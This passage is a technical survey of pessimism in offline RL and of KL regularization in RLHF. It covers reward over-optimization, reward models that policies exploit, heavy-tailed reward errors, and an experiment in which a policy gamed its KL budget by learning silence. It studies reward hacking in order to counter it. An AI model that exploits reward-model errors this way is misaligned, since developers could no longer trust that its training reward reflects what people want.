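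In longer tasks, pessimism takes several forms. Some algorithms penalize the policy for departing from the one that collected the data, which resembles a KL penalty. Others penalize rarely recorded actions, rule them out, or assume the worst value function that still fits the data. The standard guarantees for all of them assume the recorded rewards are correct.

### An early sign that the reward hardly mattered

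Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, wanted to learn a reward from people's preferences between recorded clips of behavior and then run offline RL on it. A benchmark can test a learned reward only if training on a useless reward produces poor behavior. They checked this on tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, by replacing every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. A 2021 version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, had already screened tasks this way.

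On many tasks, replacing the true rewards with their average or with zeros hardly changed performance. In hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward fast without falling, training on data from a mediocre policy gave a return of 1,152 with true rewards, 1,193 with the constant average and 964 with zeros. In halfcheetah, where the robot is a two-legged runner, training on expert data gave 468 with true rewards, 511 with the constant average and 493 with zeros.

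Shin and colleagues explained the expert case by the similarity between many offline algorithms and behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. The algorithm behind these figures, advantage-weighted regression, does the same but gives more weight to actions that turned out well. When all rewards are zero, the weights are equal and only imitation remains, which is enough if the data come from an expert. This doesn't explain the good results on data from mediocre policies. In hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so even a constant reward encourages staying upright if it is positive.

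Other tasks did need the reward. In the maze tasks, the data show an agent traveling to randomly chosen places, and only the reward identifies the goal. With wrong rewards, the return in the medium-sized maze fell from 135 to between 30 and 35, below the 45 of a policy that acts at random. In a simulation of merging traffic, it fell from 160 to about 85, compared with 117 for random actions. Shin and colleagues also used a person's comparisons of clips to teach an agent to circle a maze counterclockwise, although no clip in the data contained a full circle. The agent had to combine fragments of other journeys, and only the learned reward indicated which ones.

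### A grid world in which any reward works

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation that covers poor data as well as expert data. They tested three wrong rewards: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1 for each recorded step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

Their simplest example is a five-by-five grid containing a key and some lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, -1 for touching lava, and -0.01 for every other move. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there without penalty. The dataset has 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

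Behavior cloning copies the most common action in each state, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm, reaches the key and gets the best possible return, 0.92, whether it is trained with the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

PEVI works backward from the last step to estimate what each state is worth. If the data contain no action from a state at a given time, it assigns a floor value below any return that a real episode could produce. The lava episodes stop early, so the state in which they end keeps the floor value. The key episodes run to the end and never meet it. With zero rewards, the route to the key is therefore worth 0 and the route into the lava −1 or less. With reversed rewards, the lava pays 1, but the floor after it is −2 or lower, which brings that route to about −1 or less. The route to the key is worth about −0.92 and still wins.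 (These figures leave out PEVI's extra penalty for rarely recorded actions, which this deterministic world doesn't require.)

The wrong rewards contain no usable information about lava, but the dataset still reflects the correct goal, because whoever collected it stopped recording when the agent touched lava. Li and colleagues call this a length bias, meaning that longer episodes are better ones.

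### The theorem

The theorem shows that pessimism makes the agent stay where it has data, and that staying there is good enough if the data are of the right kind.

Let r be the true reward and r̃ the possibly wrong one in the dataset. V_r(π) is the expected return of policy π under reward r, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the pair (s, a) never occurs in the data distribution and 0 if it does. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, even though nobody gave it a constraint:

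maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

The constraint forbids ever leaving the data, and it arises because the data contain no information about rewards elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm guards against every reward function that agrees with the data, including functions that assign a huge penalty to everything unrecorded. If the possible penalty is large enough, no gain in r̃ can make up for it. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct.

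The constraint covers the agent's whole future, whereas behavior cloning copies the data one step at a time. Each step into the lava is a recorded action, so an imitator can follow the data until they run out. The constraint rules out that route from the start, which is how an agent can outperform its data without a useful reward.

The other ingredient is positive data bias. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for each r̃ in the set, every policy π that solves the constrained problem to within δ satisfies

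V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

where π* is the truly optimal policy and O(δ) is a term at most proportional to δ. A small ε means that whichever reward from the set the algorithm maximizes inside the data, the result is nearly optimal by the true reward. The theorem then says that, with high probability, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent has left the data by step t) ≤ ι

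where the sum runs over all steps t, and ι shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The first line limits the loss in true return and the second the chance of leaving familiar ground. The main assumptions are that rewards are bounded and that the data cover an optimal policy, which is single-policy coverage again.

The first part carries most of the weight, because the definition of positive bias comes close to assuming the conclusion. The useful question is therefore which datasets satisfy the definition, and Li and colleagues prove three cases:

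- The wrong reward ranks the policies that stay within the data the same way as the true one. Here the reward is right wherever it matters.
- An optimal policy produced all the data, so that staying within the data means acting optimally. Any reward will then do.
- Policies that can stay within the data for a long time are nearly optimal. This is the length bias, and it can hold even when the policies that collected the data were poor.

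Offline reinforcement learning with a wrong reward can fail even on expert data. If the expert occasionally makes a terrible move, the data include it, and the constraint depends on whether an action appears in the data, not on how often. Imitation would rarely reproduce the mistake, but an algorithm trained on a wrong reward might learn to favor it.

Li and colleagues conclude that offline RL is "doubly robust," meaning it can succeed if the reward is correct or if the data are positively biased.

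### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms to see how common positive bias is. They used about 6,600 of these agents only to choose settings. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, IQL and CQL are popular in practice, and the decision transformer predicts actions from a desired return instead of maximizing return.

The D4RL part covered hopper, halfcheetah and a two-legged walker called walker2d, with five datasets each. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from the many policies that existed during its training, and "medium-expert" data from a medium and an expert policy together. Scores are on a scale where acting at random gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The results for ATAC show both the successes and the failures:

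| Dataset | Data average | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
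| hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The most striking result comes from the medium hopper dataset. The true reward favors staying upright and moving forward, so the reversed reward penalizes both. Yet the agent trained on the reversed reward scored 91.5 and stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the agent trained on the true reward and 457 for episodes in the data. In this dataset the score is almost proportional to episode length, so learning to stay upright was nearly the same as learning the task.

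Li and colleagues deleted the recorded moments of falling when they trained on wrong rewards. The theory calls for this, because an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. A fair comparison therefore uses the true reward with the same deletion. On the random-policy hopper data, that comparison removes much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards, since the deletion alone raises the true reward's score from 5.6 to 18.8. The deletion also accounts for some failures that might otherwise be blamed on wrong rewards. On the medium walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards, but only 2.1 with the true reward after the deletion.

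Second, for every dataset and reward, they separately chose how pessimistic each algorithm should be. They tried up to four settings, kept the one with the best true score, and reported results on ten fresh random seeds. The tuning therefore used some information about the true reward, which someone with only the wrong reward would not have had.

The other large set of experiments used 15 tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons or moves objects. Each dataset had ten episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added, and the tests used new goals. On the peg insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zeros, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed ones. ATAC did well with random and reversed rewards even though, in this setup, they add up to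 more over a long failure than over a quick success. However, the researchers had changed the environment so that success ended the episode and counted as staying at the goal forever. In the original version, all episodes have the same length, and the researchers say its data generally have no positive bias.

Experiments on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that assigns costs to dangerous behavior, tested the safety half of the theorem. After every step with a cost was removed, ordinary offline RL algorithms trained on the remaining data performed comparably to specialized safe-RL methods. However, ATAC, one of the ordinary algorithms, still exceeded the cost limit on seven tasks.

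### Where the correct reward matters

Halfcheetah has no length bias because every episode runs the full 1,000 steps, regardless of the policy's quality. On the medium data, ATAC scored between 41 and 43 with wrong rewards, about the same as imitation, and 51 with the true reward. On data from a random policy, imitation scored 1.9 and ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, including the true one. CQL reached 30.7 on the same data with the true reward and at most 1.0 with a wrong one, so an algorithm that could use the true reward could learn a better policy from this data.

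Wrong rewards hurt ATAC's performance on the medium-expert data. With zero, random or reversed rewards, it scored between 41 and 46, well below plain imitation (68) and the data's own average (64). The dataset contains both slow and fast running, and an agent can do either for the full 1,000 steps without leaving the data. Pessimism keeps the agent to these recorded ways of running, and the reward determines which one it learns. It learns fast running with the true reward (91.5) and slow running with the reversed reward (41.0).

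The medium-replay datasets fail for a different reason. Hopper and walker2d can fall, so survival is informative, but the data from many policies include many ways of staying upright, some much better than others. With falls deleted, ATAC scored 99.4 on hopper with the true reward and between 48 and 77 with wrong rewards. PSPI dropped further, from 99.1 to between 31 and 47.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement over imitation comes from pessimism rather than the reward. On the hopper medium-replay data, ATAC gained about 73 points over imitation with the true reward and 39 with zero rewards, or 54% as much. For PSPI, the share was only 8% with the same data and rewards. On walker2d medium-replay, the shares were 79% for ATAC and 82% for PSPI. On the halfcheetah medium-expert data, ATAC with zero rewards did worse than imitation, so the contribution of pessimism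 without the right reward was negative. The share due to pessimism therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm.

Some Meta-World tasks needed the reward too. On the task of inserting an object by hand, ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with the true reward and 36% with all rewards set to zero, slightly less than imitation. On most tasks, the decision transformer got similar results with every reward. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not explicitly maximize return. If so, we can learn little about pessimism from its robustness.

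Diverse data thus have a drawback that researchers had tended to overlook. A wider range of behavior in the dataset raises the best result achievable with the true reward, but it also increases the number of bad policies that training on a wrong reward could produce. When the reward is doubtful, a narrower dataset may be safer.

### Measuring the bias, and which way it points

Li and colleagues turn the definition of positive bias into a number that experimenters can estimate. They train an algorithm on zero, random and reversed rewards and measure the true returns, J_zero, J_random and J_reversed. With J* as an estimate of the best possible return,

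estimated bias = J* / max( J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0 )

Suppose the best possible return is 100. If the worst of the three runs reaches 90, the estimated bias is 10. If it reaches 50, the bias is 2, and if it reaches 0, the bias is 1. When even the worst run matches the best possible return, the denominator is zero and the bias is infinite, as Li and colleagues found for ATAC on the expert data for hopper and walker2d. They recommend training on wrong rewards routinely when benchmarking, because otherwise an algorithm's good score may reflect the data rather than its ability to use a reward.

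The number depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, so a low value can mean that the data lack the bias or that the algorithm was not pessimistic enough to exploit it. Three wrong rewards are also a small sample, and a reward designed to mislead could do more damage than reversing the true one. Computing the estimate requires the true reward, which is missing when one would most like to rely on the data. Li and colleagues leave open how to measure the bias without running offline RL.

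They also warn that the bias can work against what the user wants, so that even the correct reward would not produce the right behavior. In the grid world, this would happen if the recordings stopped whenever the agent reached the key, with no sign that it could stay there, but continued when it touched lava. PEVI would then assign its floor value to the key, and the true reward of 1 for reaching it would be far too small to compensate. The theorem's assumption of single-policy coverage would not hold, because no recording would show what happens after the agent reaches the key.

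Li and colleagues see a benefit in learning from one-sided data because developers could train a system to avoid hateful speech or harm to patients without first collecting examples of either. But the same mechanism would preserve racial or gender bias in the data, and they caution that relabeling the data with a different reward would not easily remove it.

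## Whether the KL penalty works as pessimism in language models

Pessimism in offline RL and the KL penalty in language model training both discourage a policy from choosing outputs or actions that are poorly covered by the data. This similarity helps explain why RLHF can work with an imperfect reward model. It does not extend to the most striking offline result, in which agents outperformed the behavior in their data despite being trained with zero or reversed rewards. Even where the comparison fits, the KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism.

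### Where the comparison fits

Ordinary RLHF resembles offline RL because developers collect comparisons once, fit a reward model to them and then freeze it. PPO keeps sampling new responses during training, but nobody labels them, so the information about human preferences stays fixed. The reward model's scores are reliable only for responses like those people compared. A policy that maximizes the scores will tend to find responses whose scores are too high, just as a greedy learner picks a bandit arm whose only two tries happened to go well.

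A KL penalty helps if the responses missing from the comparisons are also rare under the reference model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds this condition into its setup by assuming that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. If another model wrote them, a policy can stay close to the reference model without staying close to the data.

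Even in the favorable case, the KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference model and doesn't account for uncertainty in the reward. Two responses with the same reward and the same reference probability end up equally likely, even if people have judged a thousand responses like the first and none like the second. A pessimistic learner would discount the second response's reward because so little data supports it. In the Bayesian account of Korbak and colleagues, the optimum treats the reward as evidence without discounting it for uncertainty.

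### Where it breaks down

The survival instinct that Li and colleagues found in offline RL depends on a pessimistic algorithm assigning a low value to whatever comes after the recorded steps. RLHF usually treats a complete response as one action, so nothing comes after it. Even when each token is treated as a step, a text usually stops because it is finished, and standard RLHF algorithms don't assign a low value to unrecorded continuations. Long tasks with many actions would be a closer match if the records of failed attempts ended early.

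When the model makes a single choice per prompt, any improvement at the exact optimum has to come from the reward, because a zero reward returns the reference model. If the training reward is true quality with its sign flipped, the covariance between the two is minus the variance of quality, so quality falls or stays constant as the penalty weakens. The standard RLHF objective therefore has no optimum comparable to the simulated hopper's success with a reversed reward.

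The comparison with pessimism also weakens when training collects new information, because pessimism protects against estimates that nobody can test during training. In online RLHF, people compare responses from the current policy, so they can reject a response that the reward model overrates, and developers can retrain the reward model on those judgments. In RLVR, a program checks every answer the policy produces. But new samples don't correct a systematic error in the judgments themselves, since a checker that accepts a wrong answer will accept it every time.

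### What would count as positive data bias

For a single response, positive data bias would require nearly everything in the data to be about as good as the best response available, so that even a wrong reward could do little harm. Demonstrations by careful contractors may come close to this for some prompts, but web text does not, because it contains wrong answers alongside right ones.

The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because the model gives every possible text some probability. Hardly anything is strictly outside its support, so the bias has to be a matter of degree. The formula for the odds of two responses implies that a bad response becomes more likely than a good one when its reward exceeds the good one's by more than β times the logarithm of the original odds of the good response over the bad one.

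Suppose a model gives a good answer 99% of the time, and a reversed reward gives 1 to bad answers and 0 to good ones. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives a good answer 97% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it gives one only 0.4% of the time. A model that starts at 80% falls to 60% even at β = 1. A strong starting model therefore acts somewhat like a positively biased dataset if the penalty is strong enough. Under the exact objective, though, this bias can only preserve quality the model already had.

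### Why a KL penalty is weak pessimism

Huang and colleagues prove that KL-regularized methods such as DPO lack the single-policy guarantee of pessimistic offline algorithms, which requires good coverage of only one good policy. They measure coverage by the average probability ratio instead of the largest:

C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from π

This quantity determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

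average |e| under π ≤ √C(π) · √(average e² under π_ref)

The proof by Huang and colleagues follows the same logic but uses errors in the difference between two rewards, because comparisons give information only about that difference.

KL divergence can be small even when C is large. If a policy raises a one-in-a-million response to a probability of 1% and scales all the others down by the same factor, the KL divergence is only 0.08, while C is about 101. The bound then allows the average error to be ten times the typical error under the reference model, even though the KL penalty barely increases.

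Huang and colleagues turn this into a counterexample with n comparisons and four possible responses. A safe response has quality 0.5 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one excellent (quality 1) and the other worthless. The fourth response is common and also worthless. For large n, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and a reward model may then score the worthless rare response as if it were the excellent one. If it does, the KL-regularized optimum makes that response at least as likely as the safe one whenever β is 1/(2 log n) or less. With 1,000 comparisons, that threshold is about 0.07.

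A larger β would solve this problem. At β = 1/log n, the safe response keeps 94% of the probability when n is 1,000. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which the best response is only slightly better than the alternatives. On that prompt, a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference model to choose the best response reliably. No value of β works well for both prompts, and the loss shrinks no faster than 1/log n.

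### Adding a chi-squared penalty

Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds a penalty that grows with C itself. It corresponds to the objective

maximize: average reward − β · [ (C(π) − 1)/2 + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The first term in the brackets is the chi-squared divergence. Adding it changes one line of code, replacing DPO's log z with z + log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). χPO also limits extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to 22,026. With the chi-squared term, the limit is 11.

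The difference shows up clearly in the earlier example with three responses, where the good response has reference probability 0.4 and an exploit with reward 5 has probability 0.0001. Solving for the two optima gives:

| β | Quality, KL only | Exploit's probability, KL only | Quality, chi-squared and KL | Exploit's probability, chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.009 | 0.52 | 0.0004 |
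| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.383 | 0.64 | 0.0008 |
| 0.25 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

No KL penalty can raise quality above about 0.70 here, because the policy starts producing the exploit before it stops giving the common bad response. The chi-squared term limits the shift toward the exploit while still letting the policy move away from the common bad response. At β = 1 the term lowers quality somewhat, because it adds to the KL penalty and makes the policy more conservative. It also offers no special protection when the reward model is wrong about a common response, because C stays small as the policy moves toward that response.

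To derive the general guarantee, let ε be the typical error of the reward model under the reference model. A policy can gain at most about √C · ε from overestimates, but the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to β · C, so the net gain is at most of order ε²/β. The penalty also makes the policy fall short of a good policy π* by about β · C(π*). Choosing β to balance these two losses gives a total loss of order √(C(π*)/n), multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes about 10,000 comparisons if the loss shrinks as 1/√n, but about e¹⁰⁰ if it shrinks as 1/log n.

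The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the regularized optimum. The best β also depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries, using a model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a fixed baseline:

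| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. The large differences appear when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. The chi-squared term made training much less sensitive to a bad choice of β but did not clearly improve the best achievable result. Part of its advantage at equal β comes from the combined penalty being stronger, and the χPO policies did stay closer to the reference model.

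### Imitation as another form of pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more favorable conclusion about a method that keeps the KL penalty. The method adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, usually on the preferred responses in the comparison data. The paper calls it regularized preference optimization (RPO), and others call it DPO+SFT.

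A small example shows what the extra loss does. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which response a beats response b, and a third response, c, never appears. If the reference model gives a and b equal probability, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + [π(b)/π(a)]^β )

Driving b's probability to zero minimizes this loss, whatever happens to c. A policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c therefore minimizes the loss even if c is terrible. Adding an imitation loss, −log π(a), favors moving probability from c to a. Liu and colleagues point out that β in DPO changes only the size of each example's update, while the imitation loss also changes its direction.

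Liu and colleagues start their theory with a pessimistic algorithm. For each policy, an adversary picks a reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well and makes that policy look bad relative to a baseline. The algorithm chooses the policy that does best against this adversary. They prove that its loss relative to any policy covered by the data shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Ordinary DPO lacks this kind of single-policy guarantee.

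The contest is impractical for a large model, so they reverse its order, choosing the reward model first and then the best policy for it. The problem then becomes DPO plus imitation. The two orders give the same answer if the set of possible reward models is convex, meaning roughly that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate.

Huang and colleagues challenge this assumption. Their counterexample has only two candidate reward models, and each gives its top score to a different rare response. When neither response appears in the data, neither the comparisons nor the imitation loss can distinguish the models, so DPO+SFT may choose the wrong one. If the average of the two models were also a candidate, both rare responses would score 0.5 under it, no more than the safe response, and the reversed contest would select it. The policy would then gain nothing by favoring either rare response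 over the safe one.

The disagreement is therefore about which reward models a neural network can represent. Huang and colleagues call the convexity assumption unrealistic, since the average of two networks' outputs may not match the output of any single network of the same size. Their counterexample disproves the general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real networks fail in this way. Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks, which suggests that imitation helps in practice. The imitation loss also pulls the policy toward responses that people preferred, so its benefit doesn't come only from closeness to the starting model.

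### What KL regularization does provably improve

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) give a more positive result for the KL penalty in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They prove that the number of samples needed to get within ε of the optimum can grow as 1/ε, which for small ε is far fewer than the 1/ε² of earlier analyses.

The identity behind the closed-form optimum makes the reason visible. A policy's shortfall on the regularized objective is β · KL(π ‖ π*). If the policy is the exact optimum for a slightly wrong reward r̂, this shortfall is approximately

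variance of (r̂ − r) / (2β)

With the KL penalty, an error in the reward thus causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. Estimation error typically falls as 1/√n, so its square falls as 1/n. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy from the best response to another one, and the loss is proportional to the error itself.

The reduction in samples depends on β and disappears as β falls toward ε. With β = 0.05 and a target of ε = 0.001, the faster rate requires on the order of 20,000 samples and the slower one a million, ignoring constants and the complexity of the reward model.

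This doesn't contradict the negative result, because Zhao and colleagues measure success by the regularized objective, which counts closeness to the reference model as good in itself, while Huang and colleagues measure true reward alone. The faster rate also assumes that the reference model covers every relevant response well enough for the reward model to be accurate everywhere, and pessimism is most useful when that assumption fails. The theorem deals with estimation error, which shrinks with more data. If the labels are biased, the policy converges just as efficiently to the optimum for the wrong reward.

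### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a huge training reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. This holds whether or not the errors are independent of quality. For pessimism, it means that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small overestimate.

A chi-squared penalty prevents this for many heavy-tailed errors. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the average error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation times √(C − 1), so the rise shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the reference model, provided the errors have finite variance. Kwa and colleagues illustrate their result with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has finite variance, so a chi-squared penalty controls that error even though a KL penalty does not. Neither penalty is guaranteed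 to control errors with infinite variance.

Kwa and colleagues found that the same problem can occur without a KL penalty, when one keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all the highest scores come from extreme errors.

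Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. Selecting ever higher rewards then favors middling responses with large positive errors over excellent ones. (They put the limiting quality at 0, whereas the calculation gives 1. Either way, quality stops improving although much better responses exist.) They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why over-optimization occurs even though the reward models they examined look light-tailed.

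The theorem for heavy tails shows that harmful policies with small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training. Bounding the reward also rules out the case where it grows without limit, but this can create a new error where true quality has no such bound.

### When the reference model is itself uncertain

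The preceding results all treat the reference model as safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. People may trust the humans whose text trained a model, but the penalty measures distance from the model's imitation of them. If the humans never take some action but the imitation takes it 1% of the time, a policy identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from it and infinite KL divergence from the humans.

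An honest imitator has to leave such gaps because, in an unfamiliar situation, it lacks the evidence to rule out everything that people would never do. Cohen and colleagues formalize this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis about how people behave has a variant that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing the reward. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, it starts with about 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Since the event has never happened, past data can't lower that ratio. A policy that makes the switch therefore incurs at most about Δ bits of KL divergence over its whole lifetime.

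If both the event and the reward are simple to describe, the KL penalty is small. More training data doesn't directly reduce the danger, because the amount of data isn't a term in the bound. More data only makes unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The argument assumes that the agent can find near-optimal strategies, that behavior earning near-maximal reward is bad, and that the imitator behaves like the idealized one, which no current language model does exactly. To test whether the mechanism was at least plausible, Cohen and colleagues used the pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B as the reference model and to play a student in a conversation. A policy built on the same model played the teacher and earned more reward when a classifier rated the student's reply as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned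 0.5 out of 1. Instead of a penalty, the policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for each 256-token episode.

The teacher learned to say nothing. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Further silence then added almost no divergence, because the reference model also assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's transcripts to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10.

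A KL budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a silent teacher. If they are right, the policy was further from human behavior than from the model's imitation of it. The experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, since silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. The reward was also very crude, so the failure is only weak evidence about carefully trained reward models.

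The proposed solution is a pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. If the correct hypothesis is among them, a policy's KL divergence from this model is at least as large as its divergence from the humans, so limiting the first also limits the second. The model's probabilities generally add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such a model for a large language model.

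### Putting the pessimism into the reward model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward, not the reference model. Its method, PET, further trains an ordinary reward model against best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Each training step lowers the winning response's score relative to that of a response from a reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model in agreement with the human comparisons, so scores fall mainly where the comparisons don't support them.

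Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR summaries with one-billion-parameter models. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. With 64 samples per post, best-of-n sampling won 32.0% of these comparisons when it used the ordinary reward model and 39.2% when it used the pessimistic one. PET also did better with 16, 32 and 128 samples, by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points.

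They then ran PPO on each reward model, with and without a KL penalty. The supervised reference model won 25.6% of its comparisons.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty left the policy far worse than the supervised model when the reward model was ordinary, but improved the result when the reward model was pessimistic. Large KL divergence therefore doesn't harm quality by itself. The policy needs protection from the reward model's errors, which can come from keeping it close to the base model or from correcting the reward's overestimates. Correcting the overestimates can also allow good policies that a KL penalty would exclude.

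The evidence that the KL penalty works as pessimism is stronger than the evidence that PET is a better method. An ordinary reward with a KL penalty did about as well as a pessimistic reward without one, with win rates of 40.8% and 40.2% between the two. In the same test, DPO won 38.8% of comparisons, χPO 39.2% and RPO 34.0%, so there is little sign that methods with better guarantees win by much at ordinary settings. However, PET with PPO did best on a second task, continuing movie reviews with positive sentiment, where it scored 98.3% against 95.0% for DPO, the next best method.

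PET still depends on the starting model to expose the reward model's mistakes, because that supervised model writes every response that the reward model is trained to score lower. Best-of-64 sampling can reach a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 nats from the model that writes the samples, yet the final policy moved 114 nats from the reference model and still produced good summaries. The correction evidently carried over to responses far from those used to train the reward model. PET's theorem covers only best-of-n policies, so it doesn't guarantee the same result with another dataset or a larger model.

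## Training with simpler or less accurate rewards in RLHF

A KL penalty protects a policy from a reward's mistakes about rare responses but not about common ones, so experiments are needed to find how much worse a reward can get before the policy does too. Researchers have tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula, comparing reward models of different accuracy, and flipping preference labels at random. The resulting policies were often only slightly worse. Much of this tolerance can be explained without the anchor, because the poor rewards still tended to favor better responses.

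### Rewarding length alone

RLHF tends to make answers longer, and in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of its success comes from length. They trained Llama-7B, an early 2023 model that is weak by current standards, with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains questions with long answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, where upvotes determine which of two answers counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better replies and the worse ones, the latter for instance by being told to be unhelpful. Each policy started from a supervised model, which was also the reference model for the KL penalty, and the KL coefficient was 0.04.

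Training with ordinary reward models raised average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training, 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest of the increase came from longer answers.

They next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

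r(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

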